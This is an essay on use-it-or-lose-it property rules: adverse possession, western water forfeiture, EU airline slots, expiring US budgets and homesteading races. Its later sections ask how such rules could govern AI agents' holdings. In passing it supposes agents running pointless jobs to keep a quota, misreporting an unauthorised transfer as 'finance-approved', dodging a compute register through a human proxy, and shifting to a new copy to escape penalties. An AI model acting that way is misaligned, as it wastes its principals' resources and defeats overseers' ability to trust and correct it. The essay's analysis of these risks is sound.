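Common-law courts usually ask whether possession was actual, open, exclusive, hostile and continuous for a fixed period. Possession is actual if the squatter physically uses the land much as an owner would, for example by grazing a pasture. It is open if an owner who inspected the land would notice it, and exclusive if the squatter doesn't share control with the owner or the public. It is hostile if the owner hasn't given permission, even if the squatter bears no ill will. All these conditions must hold for the whole period. *The Right to Abandon* (Strahilevitz, 2010) gives the typical period in the United States as six to ten years.

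English law similarly requires factual possession, an intention to possess, and no consent from the owner. HM Land Registry's guidance for lawyers, *Practice guide 4*, explains that the squatter must intend to keep everyone else out, including the owner as far as the law allows. The squatter need not intend to become the owner. Fencing open ground is strong evidence of possession, but walking across it every day is not, because someone might do that just to take a short cut.

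The best-known modern case, *J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v. Graham*, shows how the limitation period runs. Pye owned 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire, and its neighbours, Mr and Mrs Graham, grazed the land under an agreement that ended in 1983. Pye refused to renew the agreement because it hoped to build there and thought grazing might harm its chances of planning permission. The dates below come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd* (2007), the last ruling in the dispute.

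| Date | What happened | Effect on the 12-year clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 1983 | The grazing agreement ends. Pye has told the Grahams to leave, but they stay | Not yet running, as the next event shows |
| June 1984 | Pye sells the Grahams the standing grass for £1,100 | They have permission to cut it, and finish by 31 August |
| September 1984 | They go on farming without permission | Starts |
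| December 1984 to May 1985 | They write to ask for a new agreement, and Pye does not reply | Keeps running |
| April 1986 | One Pye company transfers the land to another | Keeps running against the new owner |
| September 1996 | Twelve years have passed | Runs out |
| 1997 | Mr Graham enters his claim at the Land Registry | |
| April 1998 | Pye goes to court | More than 18 months too late |

At any time before September 1996, Pye could have kept the land by asking for rent. The Grahams would happily have paid, and would then have occupied the land with permission. If they had refused, Pye could have started a claim to recover the land, which would also have stopped the limitation period.

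### From the High Court to Strasbourg

The High Court ruled for the Grahams in 2000, though the judge, Neuberger, called the result "illogical and disproportionate". The Court of Appeal reversed his decision the next year because it thought the Grahams had not intended to possess the land. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored Neuberger's decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson saw no contradiction between occupying land and being willing to pay for it if asked. The Grahams had also done more on the land than a grazing agreement would have allowed, which showed they meant to use it as they thought best.

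Lord Bingham agreed reluctantly. He thought the Grahams had behaved honourably, but they had already used the land for free for 12 years, and he found it hard to see why they should then get to own it without paying Pye anything. Pye put its loss at more than £10 million, but the British government valued the land at £785,000 in 1996 and £2.5 million in 2002.

Pye then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that English law had violated its right to property. In 2005 a panel of seven judges agreed by four votes to three, partly because Pye had received neither compensation nor a formal warning. A panel of 17 judges overturned that decision in 2007 by ten votes to seven. The majority treated the 12-year limit as a general rule about land disputes, not as a confiscation. They thought a duty to pay compensation would fit badly with a time limit meant to end such disputes, and they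 stressed how little Pye would have had to do to keep its land.

### Why let a squatter win?

The usual argument for adverse possession starts from the reasons most lawsuits have deadlines. Evidence disappears over time, and people need to rely on a position that nobody has challenged for years. A deadline also penalises owners who neglect their rights. But the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, pointed out in 1998 that adverse possession goes further than an ordinary deadline. It gives the squatter the land as well as a defence, and sometimes the owner who loses the land is blameless, because occupation isn't always easy to detect.

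Reliance is a better reason for transferring the land. Someone who honestly mistakes a boundary may spend a lot of money on the wrong side of it. The doctrine also settles ownership where neighbours have swapped fields without formal paperwork, or where an owner has vanished and nobody else could sell the land. In the Pye case, the British government also argued that a time limit encourages owners to use a scarce resource.

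The facts of the case fit these arguments poorly. Neuberger observed that there was no real uncertainty to resolve, since anyone could look up the owner in the register. The Grahams knew that the land was Pye's and had made no mistake about the boundary. They farmed the land throughout, so it was not idle. The threat of losing the land did not lead Pye to use it.

### Notice to the owner

Lord Hope, another House of Lords judge, thought the main unfairness was the lack of safeguards for an owner who had overlooked the problem. Parliament had just added some safeguards in the *Land Registration Act 2002*, most of which took effect in October 2003. According to the Act's official *Explanatory Notes* (2002), occupation of registered land, however long, no longer ends the owner's title by itself. The older rules still apply to unregistered land.

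A squatter can now apply to become the registered owner after ten years. The Land Registry must then notify the existing owner, who has 65 working days to respond. If the owner does not respond, the squatter gets the land. Pawlowski (2017) explains that the law assumes such an owner has abandoned the land, which is a much safer inference after a warning than after disuse alone.

If the owner serves a formal counter-notice, the application normally fails. The owner then has two years to remove the squatter, start a claim for possession, or agree terms on which the squatter can stay. An owner who does none of these can still lose the land, because the squatter may apply again and the owner's opposition no longer blocks the application.

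Three kinds of squatter can succeed at the first attempt despite a counter-notice. The first has acted to their detriment because they believed the land was theirs, and the owner encouraged or knowingly allowed that belief. The second has some separate right to the land, for instance because they paid for it but never received the title. The third has reasonably believed for at least ten years that a strip beside their own land belonged to them, and nobody has officially fixed the exact boundary.

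In *Brown v Ridley*, a dispute about the boundary exception, a previous owner had put a fence and hedge in the wrong place. The Ridleys used the strip on their side as a garden and later as part of the site for a new house. In about February 2018 they stopped reasonably believing that the strip was theirs, but they did not apply for it until December 2019. The UK Supreme Court (2025) ruled unanimously that any ten years of reasonable belief during the occupation was enough. Otherwise people would have to apply as soon as they began to doubt the boundary, which would encourage quarrels between neighbours. Many claims arise from boundary mistakes like this one, according to a discussion paper by the law reform body LRC (2023).

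Under the new rules, Pye would probably have kept its land. An application by the Grahams would have alerted it, none of the exceptions seems to fit them, and Pye went to court once it faced a formal claim. The Act therefore protects owners who leave their land unused, as long as they respond when notified of a claim. Councils and other public bodies with scattered plots have registered them voluntarily, largely to get this protection.

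### Why not let owners walk away?

American courts generally don't let owners abandon land, although they let people abandon movable goods. They also let people gain title to land by adverse possession, but make it difficult to gain title to goods that way. Strahilevitz finds this contrast hard to justify.

In one Maryland case, a divorcing couple walked away from their home, and the husband's parents took it over and paid the mortgage and taxes. When their son sued for the house decades later, the court ruled that it belonged to the parents by adverse possession, not because the couple had abandoned it. An owner who wants to be rid of land can't speed this up by inviting a squatter to take it, because the invitation is permission, and possession with permission isn't hostile, as adverse possession requires.

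The conventional argument for preferring adverse possession to abandonment is that the land always has a user who values it, whereas abandoned land may sit empty until somebody claims it. Strahilevitz replies that squatters who know the land isn't theirs have little reason to improve it more than the law requires until the limitation period ends. Someone who claims abandoned land owns it immediately and can put it to its best use. Advertising the land would shorten the time it sits empty. He attributes the existing rule to "path dependence, not economic logic", and would let owners abandon land with a positive market value by recording a public notice. Contaminated land is different because nobody would want to claim it.

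In *Adverse Possession, Private-Zoning Waiver & Desuetude*, Shepard (2011) sees adverse possession as a process of abandonment and recapture. He would apply it to government land, which is usually exempt, and would let squatters who know the land isn't theirs benefit as well as honest ones. Pye fits this view poorly because it neglected the Grahams' letters without abandoning the field, which it plainly wanted to keep and build on.

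### Idle land and urgent need

A family that needs somewhere to grow food this summer can't wait ten years for title. Ela's *Property and the Problem of Disuse* looks at how Chicago reformers have dealt with this problem since the early twentieth century. In Englewood, on the South Side, the city alone has held more than a thousand vacant lots in recent years, nearly a tenth of the neighbourhood's area. Private owners hold several thousand more. Nearly half of Englewood's households live below the poverty line.

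Many property scholars argue that the right to exclude others is the core of ownership because it helps people put things to use. Ela objects that the same right lets owners leave land idle even when people nearby badly need it. Chicago's reformers have mapped vacant lots, matched them with people who wanted to farm or garden, argued publicly for using them, and tried to make idle land socially unacceptable, a combination Ela calls the "use fix". They have seldom begun by attacking the right to exclude. Reformers elsewhere have used similar methods to open up empty homes and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to find space for people in quarantine.

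The gardeners have permission, so their use can't become adverse possession. Owners can agree to lend a lot more easily because they don't risk losing title to it, but the gardeners gain no lasting claim. Ela found that these schemes repeatedly failed to become permanent, and that opponents decisively blocked proposals, inspired by the schemes, to limit the right to exclude.

### Could anyone squat on a digital holding?

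Adverse possession could apply to an AI agent's holdings only if another user could occupy a resource while the agent still held title to it, and the agent could see this happening. It would also require a reliable record of title, so that a registrar knew whom to warn and what to change.

Land meets these conditions well because, as Strahilevitz points out, it can't move or be destroyed and there is already a system for recording who owns it. Courts are more cautious with things that a possessor can hide. In New Jersey, an owner's time to sue over movable goods starts only when the owner knows, or reasonably should know, where the thing is and who has it. In New York, the time to sue a good-faith buyer starts only after the owner has asked for the thing back and the buyer has refused. A copied password is also easy to hide, so it is more like a stolen painting than like land.

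Suppose an agent has a quota of 1,000 processor hours a month and uses only 100. Another agent can't simply take over the other 900. If it breaks in with the first agent's login, its work may look like the first agent's own, so its possession is not open, and a rule that rewarded it would encourage theft. If the cloud provider lends it the spare hours, the second agent has permission, and the arrangement resembles Ela's gardens more than the Grahams' farm. No squatter is needed anyway, because the provider has a good record of who holds which quota, can see that 900 hours are going unused, and can cut the quota itself.

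An unused domain name is easier to observe, since anyone can check whether it leads to a website, and a registry records each name. But it too is hard to occupy. The registered holder decides where the name leads, so an outsider can normally use it only by taking over the holder's account or getting the registration changed. People call speculators who stockpile names "cybersquatters", but in land law they would be the idle owners. The nearest equivalent to the Grahams would be someone who hijacked a forgotten name and openly ran a shop on it for ten years. But the hijacker would have started by taking control of the name without permission, whereas the Grahams stayed where they already were. Forgotten names also become available without a squatter if their holders stop paying to renew them.

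The notice procedure in the 2002 Act would be easier to borrow than the occupation requirement. Anyone who wanted an idle quota or domain name could apply for it, and the holder would lose it by failing to answer a warning within a set time. This could clear out many forgotten holdings, but it would do much less about deliberate hoarding by an agent. Pye lost its land after leaving its neighbours' letters unanswered for years, whereas an AI agent could answer every warning within seconds and with almost no effort.

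## Does a duty to use cause waste?

A duty to use a resource can lead people to use it only to avoid losing it. When Procter & Gamble did this with trademarks, it wasted little more than some labels and staff time. The same behaviour wastes more when the resource is water, jet fuel or public money. The evidence of waste is strongest for public money, because two economists have compared what US agencies buy in the last week of the year with what they buy earlier.

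### Water in the western United States

Western states share out scarce water mainly by prior appropriation, which gives the first person to take water from a stream and use it priority over everyone who comes later. In a dry year, a senior user may take a full entitlement before a junior user gets anything. *How Good Is an Old Water Right?* (Neuman and Hirokawa, 2000) traces the rule to mining camps, where miners already settled disputes over claims this way. An early right can be very valuable. Settlers had claimed all the summer flow of Colorado's lower Arkansas River by 1883, and nobody whose right dates from after 1874 can rely on getting any of it.

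The right covers only "beneficial use", such as irrigating crops. At common law, users could lose it only by abandonment, which depends on intent. Most western states later added forfeiture statutes. In Idaho, for example, users forfeit the right after five years of non-use. Colorado and Montana kept the abandonment rule but presume abandonment after ten years of non-use. Even so, challengers in one Colorado dispute had to prove abandonment of rights that had gone unused for 22 and 54 years.

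The forfeiture statutes were meant to stop speculation. *Why Does Idaho's Water Law Regime Provide for Forfeiture of Water Rights?* (Anderson and Kraft, 2012) reports that Elwood Mead, the engineer who designed Wyoming's water code of 1890, feared that companies would buy up the West's water and charge settlers high prices for it. Idaho copied the code's forfeiture rule in 1903. Supporters compared the speculator to the dog in Aesop's fable that doesn't eat the hay in the manger but keeps the ox from eating it.

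But the same rule can discourage a farmer from saving water. Suppose a farmer has a right to 100 units a year and uses all of it to flood the fields. Sprinklers would need only 60, but a farmer who installs them may forfeit the other 40 after five years of not using them. If electricity then becomes too expensive to run the sprinklers, the farmer won't have enough water to go back to flooding. The farmer is safer if they keep taking 100 units, even though a junior user downstream may not get enough.

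Lawyers' partial answer is that a water right never covers more than its holder reasonably needs. A farmer who pours water into a ditch for no purpose isn't making beneficial use of it and so doesn't protect the right. However, a court may accept an old irrigation method as reasonable even if it uses a lot of water. The use test therefore rules out the most obvious waste but still gives farmers a reason to put off improvements.

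Anderson and Kraft present this as a plausible worry but do not measure how much water is wasted. The threat of forfeiture may also be weaker than it looks, because Idaho courts demand clear and convincing evidence of non-use and state officials rarely look for unused rights. Still, Idaho's legislature changed the law to address the worry. In 2002 it protected rights that their holders place in the state's water bank, which rents the water to other users. In 2003 it protected farmers who use less water through conservation, as long as they still achieve the full beneficial use.

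Some of Idaho's other exceptions defeat the original purpose of forfeiture. Since 2008, a mining company has been able to keep an unused water right while low mineral prices hold back its production. Anderson and Kraft say that this "virtually guarantees speculation". A court also stopped counting non-use towards forfeiture for claims in a huge legal review of water rights in the Snake River basin. Someone who stopped irrigating in 1986, filed a claim in 1990 and received a decree in 2004 could keep the right after 18 years of non-use.

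By 2012, Idaho had eleven statutory exceptions, and its courts had added several more. Anderson and Kraft conclude that the only holders at much risk were those who didn't know the rule, couldn't afford a lawyer or didn't bother to act. Small farmers, whom Mead had wanted to protect, were often in this group.

### Near-empty flights

At busy European airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to take off or land at a set time. Independent coordinators allocate slots for a summer or winter season. According to *'Ghost flights'* (Soone, 2022), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, an airline that uses at least 80% of a series of slots normally keeps the series for the same season the following year. Otherwise, the series goes into a pool for other airlines.

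Under an 80% threshold, an airline with a slot every Tuesday for 20 weeks must fly 16 times to keep it and can cancel the other four flights freely. If demand collapses and only eight flights are worth running, the airline must either fly eight more at a loss or give up the slot. It will fly if it expects the slot to be worth more than those losses. At a threshold of 50%, it would need only two extra flights.

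The European Union has often relaxed the rule when demand collapsed, including after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the economic crisis in 2009. It suspended the rule again in March 2020 because of Covid-19. A year later it brought back a threshold of 50%, and for summer 2021 it also let airlines return half of their series in advance without losing them for the following year. In July 2021, before the Omicron variant arrived, the Commission kept the 50% threshold for the coming winter.

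Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, told a German newspaper that his group would have to run "18,000 extra, unnecessary flights" that winter to keep its slots, according to City A.M.'s *Ryanair calls on EU to ignore ghost flights claims*. The group, which includes Brussels Airlines, Swiss and Austrian, had already cut 33,000 flights. Euronews (2022) described the extra flights as "empty", and Belgium's transport minister called the practice nonsense.

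Lufthansa denied that the planes were empty. According to DW's *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'* (2022), the airline said that these were normal flights, open to passengers and cargo, with weak demand. The figure of 18,000 therefore counts flights that Lufthansa would rather have cancelled and doesn't show how many seats were empty. Greenpeace later published an estimate for all of Europe, but National Geographic's *More than 10,000 'ghost flights' flew over European skies in winter 2021/22* explains that it was extrapolated from Lufthansa's figure, so it is not independent evidence that other airlines were doing the same.

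The Commission's chief spokesman said he had seen no evidence of empty flights and that any airline flying them was making a commercial choice. Airlines could also ask for an exemption if they had a valid reason for not using a slot. Another spokesman cited data showing that European air traffic in early 2022 was at 77% of its pre-pandemic level, according to Over60. That is well above the 50% threshold, but the threshold applied to each series of slots separately, so an airline with busy planes on most routes could still have flown some series only to reach it.

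Two low-cost rivals objected for different reasons. Ryanair told Lufthansa to sell the seats cheaply, which would have made the flights more useful to the public but burned at least as much fuel. Wizz Air's chief executive said that airlines unable to use their slots should give them up to competitors that could, and that relaxing the rule protected older airlines from competition. Ryanair and Wizz Air could gain if Lufthansa lost slots, and Lufthansa could gain from a lower threshold.

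The Commission set the threshold for summer 2022 at 64%. The European Parliament's *Extension of measures for temporary relief from the slot utilisation rules* says this was below expected traffic, to leave airlines a margin for late cancellations. A lower threshold reduces pointless flying but also makes it easier for airlines to keep rivals out. Regulators have to set the threshold before they know what demand will be. The Commission chose 50% for winter 2021–22 several months before the Omicron variant was identified.

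### Budgets that expire

Most US federal agencies must commit their discretionary budget by 30 September or return what is left to the Treasury. Unlike a slot or a water right, a budget is used up when it is spent, but the incentive is similar. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, explain that an agency holds some money back because it doesn't know what it will need later in the year. If no emergency comes, it has to spend the reserve in a hurry. It gains nothing by returning the money, and it may fear that Congress will cut its next budget if it leaves money unspent.

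Liebman and Mahoney examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast said he used to get a call at 9 pm every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, asking if he could spend anything in the three hours he had left. The contract data fit his story, since spending on small contracts in the Pacific time zone rose 75% on the last day.

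Money spent in a late rush can still be well spent, because an agency can plan good purchases in advance and wait to see if it can afford them. So Liebman and Mahoney also compared the quality of 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion in total. Each had an official rating from 0 to 10, based on cost, schedule and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times higher for projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year, depending on which other differences the researchers took into account. In one comparison, those projects were rated one point lower on average.

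Some very large projects account for much of this result. Projects rated below the middle category received 48.7% of last-week spending, compared with 8.6% of spending in the rest of the year. When every project counts equally, 10.6% of last-week projects and 5.7% of the others had such ratings. The gap comes from the information officers' assessments. The cost and schedule scores showed no significant difference, but they are less reliable because agencies could reset targets they had missed.

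Liebman and Mahoney tested two other explanations for the low ratings. One was that badly run offices leave their contracts until September, but the gap was about as large when they compared projects from the same office. The other was that information officers marked a project down because they remembered that it had begun in a rush. This is unlikely too, because officers who had arrived within the past three years gave similarly low ratings.

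It is harder to tell whether agencies chose worse projects in September or managed good ones badly because staff were overloaded. Some signs suggest haste, such as a rise in the share of contracts that attracted only one bid. If overload is the main cause, giving agencies different deadlines within the year would help. It would not stop agencies from funding projects only because they would otherwise lose the money.

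Federal law tries to stop agencies from stockpiling by generally barring them from using this year's money to meet next year's needs. One agency broke this rule by ordering petrol three days before the year ended, for monthly delivery over the next year. As a result of the rule, fuel spending rises very little in the last week of the year, while spending on construction, furniture and office equipment rises sharply. The rule stops the most obvious way to use up a budget, but agencies can still spend leftover money on things like refurbishing offices.

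Since 1992, the Department of Justice has been able to carry over some unspent money for information technology and related projects. It committed only 3.4% of its technology spending in the last week of the year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. It could not carry over most of its other money, and it committed 9.3% of that other spending in the last week, close to the 8.5% elsewhere. This suggests that the carry-over reduced last-week technology spending, since a generally more careful department would have had a low last-week share for both kinds of spending. There is almost no evidence about the effect on quality, because only one of the department's 15 rated technology projects began in the last week.

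Liebman and Mahoney also built a simulation to estimate what all agencies could gain by carrying money over. If agencies could do so, Congress could give them 87 cents for every dollar they now receive, and their spending would be worth just as much. Giving agencies one extra month to spend their money would achieve 41% of the possible improvement, and four extra months would achieve 90%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that Congress won't cut an agency's next budget by the amount it saved. Such cuts are a real risk. Senator Tom Coburn, for example, criticised the Justice Department for keeping "unneeded and unspent money" instead of returning it to taxpayers.

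### Farming too soon

A rule that gives a right to the first user can also cause waste before anyone holds the right, because people start using the resource too early. Haddock illustrates this in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* with a model adapted from the economist Yoram Barzel. Farmers in the East are watching an empty plot in the West. The labour and equipment for one farm produce 200 a year in the East. In the West they would produce 200 in the break-even year, 10 less for each year before that and 10 more for each year after.

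Everyone would be best off if a farmer moved in the break-even year. At an interest rate of 10%, the extra income from all later years is worth 1,100 in that year. But if the first person to farm the plot gets to own it, somebody will move a year early and lose only 10. Another farmer will then see a profit in moving two years early, and so on. The table shows how the gain shrinks, with all amounts valued in the break-even year.

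| When the farmer moves | Income lost by moving early | Extra income later | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-even year | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 5 years early | 214 | 1,100 | 886 |
| 8 years early | 628 | 1,100 | 472 |
| 10 years early | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |

The race ends with a farmer moving ten years early to land that at first produces only half as much as a farm in the East. The losses from moving that early cancel out the whole benefit of the new land.

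*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) applied this reasoning to American homesteading. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers free land but required them to live on it and farm it for five years. Raz (2019) reports that critics have long said the Act encouraged people to farm land when doing so was inefficient.

Settlers in Oklahoma raced for plots. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied more than 73,000 claims from five land rushes and a lottery. People raced faster for better land, which suggests that racing used up some of that land's extra value. Bohanon and Coelho (1998) likewise concluded that the competition used up some, if not all, of the settlers' gain from the free land. In Haddock's example, the whole gain disappears because the farmers are alike and know what the land will be worth. A real settler with a faster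 horse or lower costs could keep part of it.

Haddock would prefer the government to own the land first and auction it. The winning bidder can then wait until farming pays, because nobody else can claim the plot in the meantime. A use rule could bring the problem back by forcing the winner to start too early. Some FCC licensees faced this risk when their deadlines came before the equipment was available. Haddock also points out that people will sacrifice less to win a right that expires, such as a patent.

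### When the waste is large

A holder has reason to make pointless use of something whenever losing the right would be worse. This is most likely when the right is valuable and use is easy to stage. Such use wastes little if it takes few resources from anyone, as with Procter & Gamble's labels. The waste is greatest when the holder loses little from the use and other people lose a lot. A federal agency loses nothing by spending money that is about to expire, but taxpayers do. A senior water user may lose little by flooding a field while a junior user goes without. An AI agent that ran pointless jobs to keep its processor quota could be in the same position if its principal paid the bill. Airlines, by contrast, pay for their own fuel and crews, which gives them a reason to cancel as many flights as the rule allows.

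The amount of waste also depends on the size of the penalty. If an airline is one flight short of the threshold, one more flight may be worth as much to it as the whole series of slots. If it lost slots only in proportion to the flights it missed, it would have less reason to fly an almost empty plane. The FCC's "keep what you serve" rule works roughly this way for radio licences.

Legislators can also reduce waste by letting holders save without penalty, but this can protect the idle holdings that a use rule is meant to free. The Justice Department's carry-over and Idaho's exception for mines both let a holder keep something nobody is using. Idaho's water bank avoids much of this problem, because a farmer who doesn't need the water this year can keep the right to it while someone else rents and uses the water.

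## Who holds what an AI agent holds?

Under present law an AI agent owns nothing, so when it wastes or loses a processor quota, its principal bears the loss. A use-it-or-lose-it rule for agents therefore has to apply to the people and companies that own the resources, unless legislators change who can own them.

### Title and control

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe today's AI systems as the property of the companies that create them. The things an agent handles usually belong to someone other than its developer. When a firm uses an agent to buy office supplies, the developer owns the model, the firm owns the money, and the agent has only a card number.

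The legal owner of what an agent holds may not control it. Some agents, such as those of Spore.fun, keep money in a blockchain wallet, where a secret number called a private key authorises payments. If only the running program has that key, the agent's creator can't spend the money, even if a court declares that it belongs to the creator. A cloud provider, by contrast, can cancel a quota in seconds without first settling who owns it.

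A use rule normally takes away a legal right. That was enough for Procter & Gamble's unused brand names, because they were valuable only as long as courts would enforce them. But an agent can keep reading a database after its principal has lost the right to it, until somebody cancels the password. For most of what agents hold, the rule therefore has to end access as well as the legal right.

### Bills in the United States and Argentina

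American state legislators have mostly tried to rule out ownership by AI systems. Since 2022, bills in 12 states have sought to deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to have rights and duties of one's own (Alexander and Caviola, 2026). Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's, the first, also covered animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities, and the public debate was mainly about those. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin concentrate on AI and list things it may not do, such as own property or hold corporate office.

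Alexander and Caviola, who think these bills are premature, expect the four laws to have little immediate effect because AI systems had no rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising such rights later. They also leave open whether AI agents may run a corporation, which is already a legal person. A ban on AI ownership would simplify a use-it-or-lose-it rule, since any notice would have to go to a human or a company.

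The AI AGENT Act of 2026, a federal bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner, deals with what agents may do rather than what they may own. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes it, the bill would require consumer agents to have their users' authorisation, which would be limited in scope and revocable, and to keep records of their actions. It would therefore provide the record of use and the means of withdrawing access that a use-it-or-lose-it rule needs.

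On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a company law reform that would create two new kinds of company. According to La Prensa's *El Senado debate la ley de Sociedades que permite armar empresas* (2026), an "automated company" would operate through algorithms or AI and need no employees for its ordinary business. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, would be wholly or partly autonomous and would issue its shares as digital tokens. El Cronista reports that Argentine law currently has no concept of a company without people behind it.

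Argentina's plan for AI-run companies relies on humans more than its publicity suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that the new companies could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders. But a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That liability ends once the company is registered, and the company's own assets then become the main source of compensation for anyone it harms.

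ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI, and reports experts' warnings that nobody would be held responsible for what the AI did. However, the bill's articles on DAOs make the company the legal person and require its administrators to be human. The bill had not passed by late September.

A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, is stricter. Under the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, every automated company would have to name a person living in Argentina who answers for the lawful running of its systems. If the post stays vacant for 30 days, the administrators and members who allowed this become personally liable for obligations that arise during the vacancy. The company can regain limited liability for later obligations by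 filling the post. This is a forfeiture rule with a deadline, but it is triggered by a vacant post rather than an idle asset. The bill's articles on automated companies contain no duty to use what the company owns.

### When the principal is the owner

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the law and economics of agency relationships, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. Both fields deal with the long-standing problems that arise because the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, how often it must report back, or whether it may delegate.

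If an agent opens seller accounts on five platforms, settles on one and keeps the other four, the user is the legal holder of all five. Under a use rule, the platforms would notify the user, who would have to prove use or lose the accounts. But the user may not know the accounts exist. A patent owner such as Bayer has the best evidence of its own use, whereas the user would have to rely on the agent, which may be wrong or misleading, like the model that called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The platforms' own logs would be safer evidence.

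Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. The doubt about incentives matters less for a use rule than for a fine, because somebody still closes the four accounts even if the rule fails to change the agent's behaviour. People can also see that an agent hasn't logged in for three months without interpreting its reasoning. If the agent does log in, the difficulty returns, because someone must judge whether it was working or making token use of the account. Speed is a problem in either case, since an agent can open accounts faster than people can review them.

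The user's loss can also prompt better instructions, such as telling the agent to close accounts when it has finished with them. This assumes that the user controls the agent. The Regulatory Review summarises an argument by the law professor Christina Lee that developers are "shadow principals", who continue to influence an agent out of the user's sight. If a developer's default settings make every agent keep every account, the users who receive notices didn't cause the problem and may be unable to fix it, so a duty on the developer would be more effective.

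The duty to hand back what an agent no longer needs could even rest on the agent. In another article that The Regulatory Review summarises, O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent could then have this duty even if it owned nothing. A developer would still have to build an agent that complied.

### A company that AI agents run

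*How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. Like any corporation, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An act on its behalf would have legal effect only with a secure digital certificate, which the human owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions down to other agents.

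The certificate would link each act to an identifiable owner. The proposal also aims to create an entity that penalties can influence. It is hard to say where one AI agent ends and another begins, because a swarm of copies may share one goal and a single model may serve several conflicting goals. *How to Count AIs* predicts that property will draw the boundary. A manager needs the company's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. Companies that choose badly will squander their resources and fail. Those that survive should behave like single agents with stable goals, so the threat of losing assets should influence them.

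A use-it-or-lose-it rule would suit an A-corp well. A registrar would know where to send a notice, the company could prove use from its record of certified acts, and forfeiture would take away something its managers need. The human owner would share the loss and could press the managers to avoid it.

But the process that is supposed to give A-corps stable goals would probably also encourage hoarding. If a company fails when it runs out of computing power, the survivors will tend to be those that kept plenty in reserve. Their managers would have good reason to hold more than any current task required, and human owners might approve. A-corps would thus make a use rule easier to enforce, but they would also increase the hoarding it is meant to limit.

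### Agents with no traceable owner

Neither arrangement works if nobody can find the owner. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and handles payments. If the record of its owners disappeared, it would keep running. Some owners might arrange this deliberately. A tax-filing service that nobody appeared to own could escape tax and undercut competitors that paid it.

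Under Fagan's solution, an AI system that can be traced to its originator belongs to the originator. If it is untraceable but sits on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, it goes with the server. If it is untraceable and runs on a shared cloud, it goes to whoever first takes custody. This resembles adverse possession, in which a possessor displaces an absent owner, but it doesn't require the long wait. If capturing the AI would cost more than it is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

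Until someone takes custody, there is nobody to notify under a use rule and nobody who would change anything to avoid a loss. The rule might not apply anyway, because the newsletter is active; the problem is that nobody is responsible for it. Fagan's rule would therefore have to supply an owner first. The new custodian would probably also get any passwords and wallet keys the software stored, and a use rule could then apply to the custodian as it would to any other principal.

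In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson explores, but does not recommend, leaving such agents ownerless and requiring them to hold assets that courts could take when the agents cause harm. This would work only if an agent had a lasting identity, valued money and faced a legal system that could reach its assets.

Controlling access to computing power is the most promising way to put pressure on agents, because they can't run without it and humans sell it through channels that the law can regulate. Providers could refuse any agent that was not on a register. A fine would then matter even to an agent that wanted only to read Proust, because it would have less computing power for reading. Pearson concedes that an agent could get around the register by paying a person to open an account for it.

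The money that Pearson's agents would set aside is meant to sit idle. A use rule that confiscated it would leave victims with nothing to claim, so the rule would have to count money held as security as being in use. Insurance might avoid this conflict. The Argentine deputies' bill would require larger or riskier automated companies to insure against damage that their systems cause to others.

### When the AI is the owner

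Salib and Goldstein go furthest: they would let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, as corporations already can. Their proposal concerns systems that are at least as capable as humans and pursue goals their makers did not intend. The table compares what each arrangement would mean for a use rule.

| Arrangement | Who gets notice | Who must prove use | Whose loss might change behaviour |
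| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The principal owns the holding | The principal | The principal, from the agent's or provider's records | The principal's |
| An A-corp owns it | The company and its human owner | The company, from its certified acts | The company's, and so its AI managers' |
| Nobody can trace the owner | Nobody until someone takes custody | Nobody, then the new custodian | Nobody's, then the custodian's |
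| The AI owns it | The AI | The AI | The AI's, if it lasts and wants the holding |

If the AI is the owner, the party that decides how to use the holding is also the one that receives notice, must prove use, and bears the loss. This avoids the problem of a principal owning five accounts that only its agent knows about. But the AI also controls the evidence about itself, and if it can move its work to a new copy under a new name, the penalty may fall on an identity it no longer uses.

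### Does forfeiture undermine peaceful trade?

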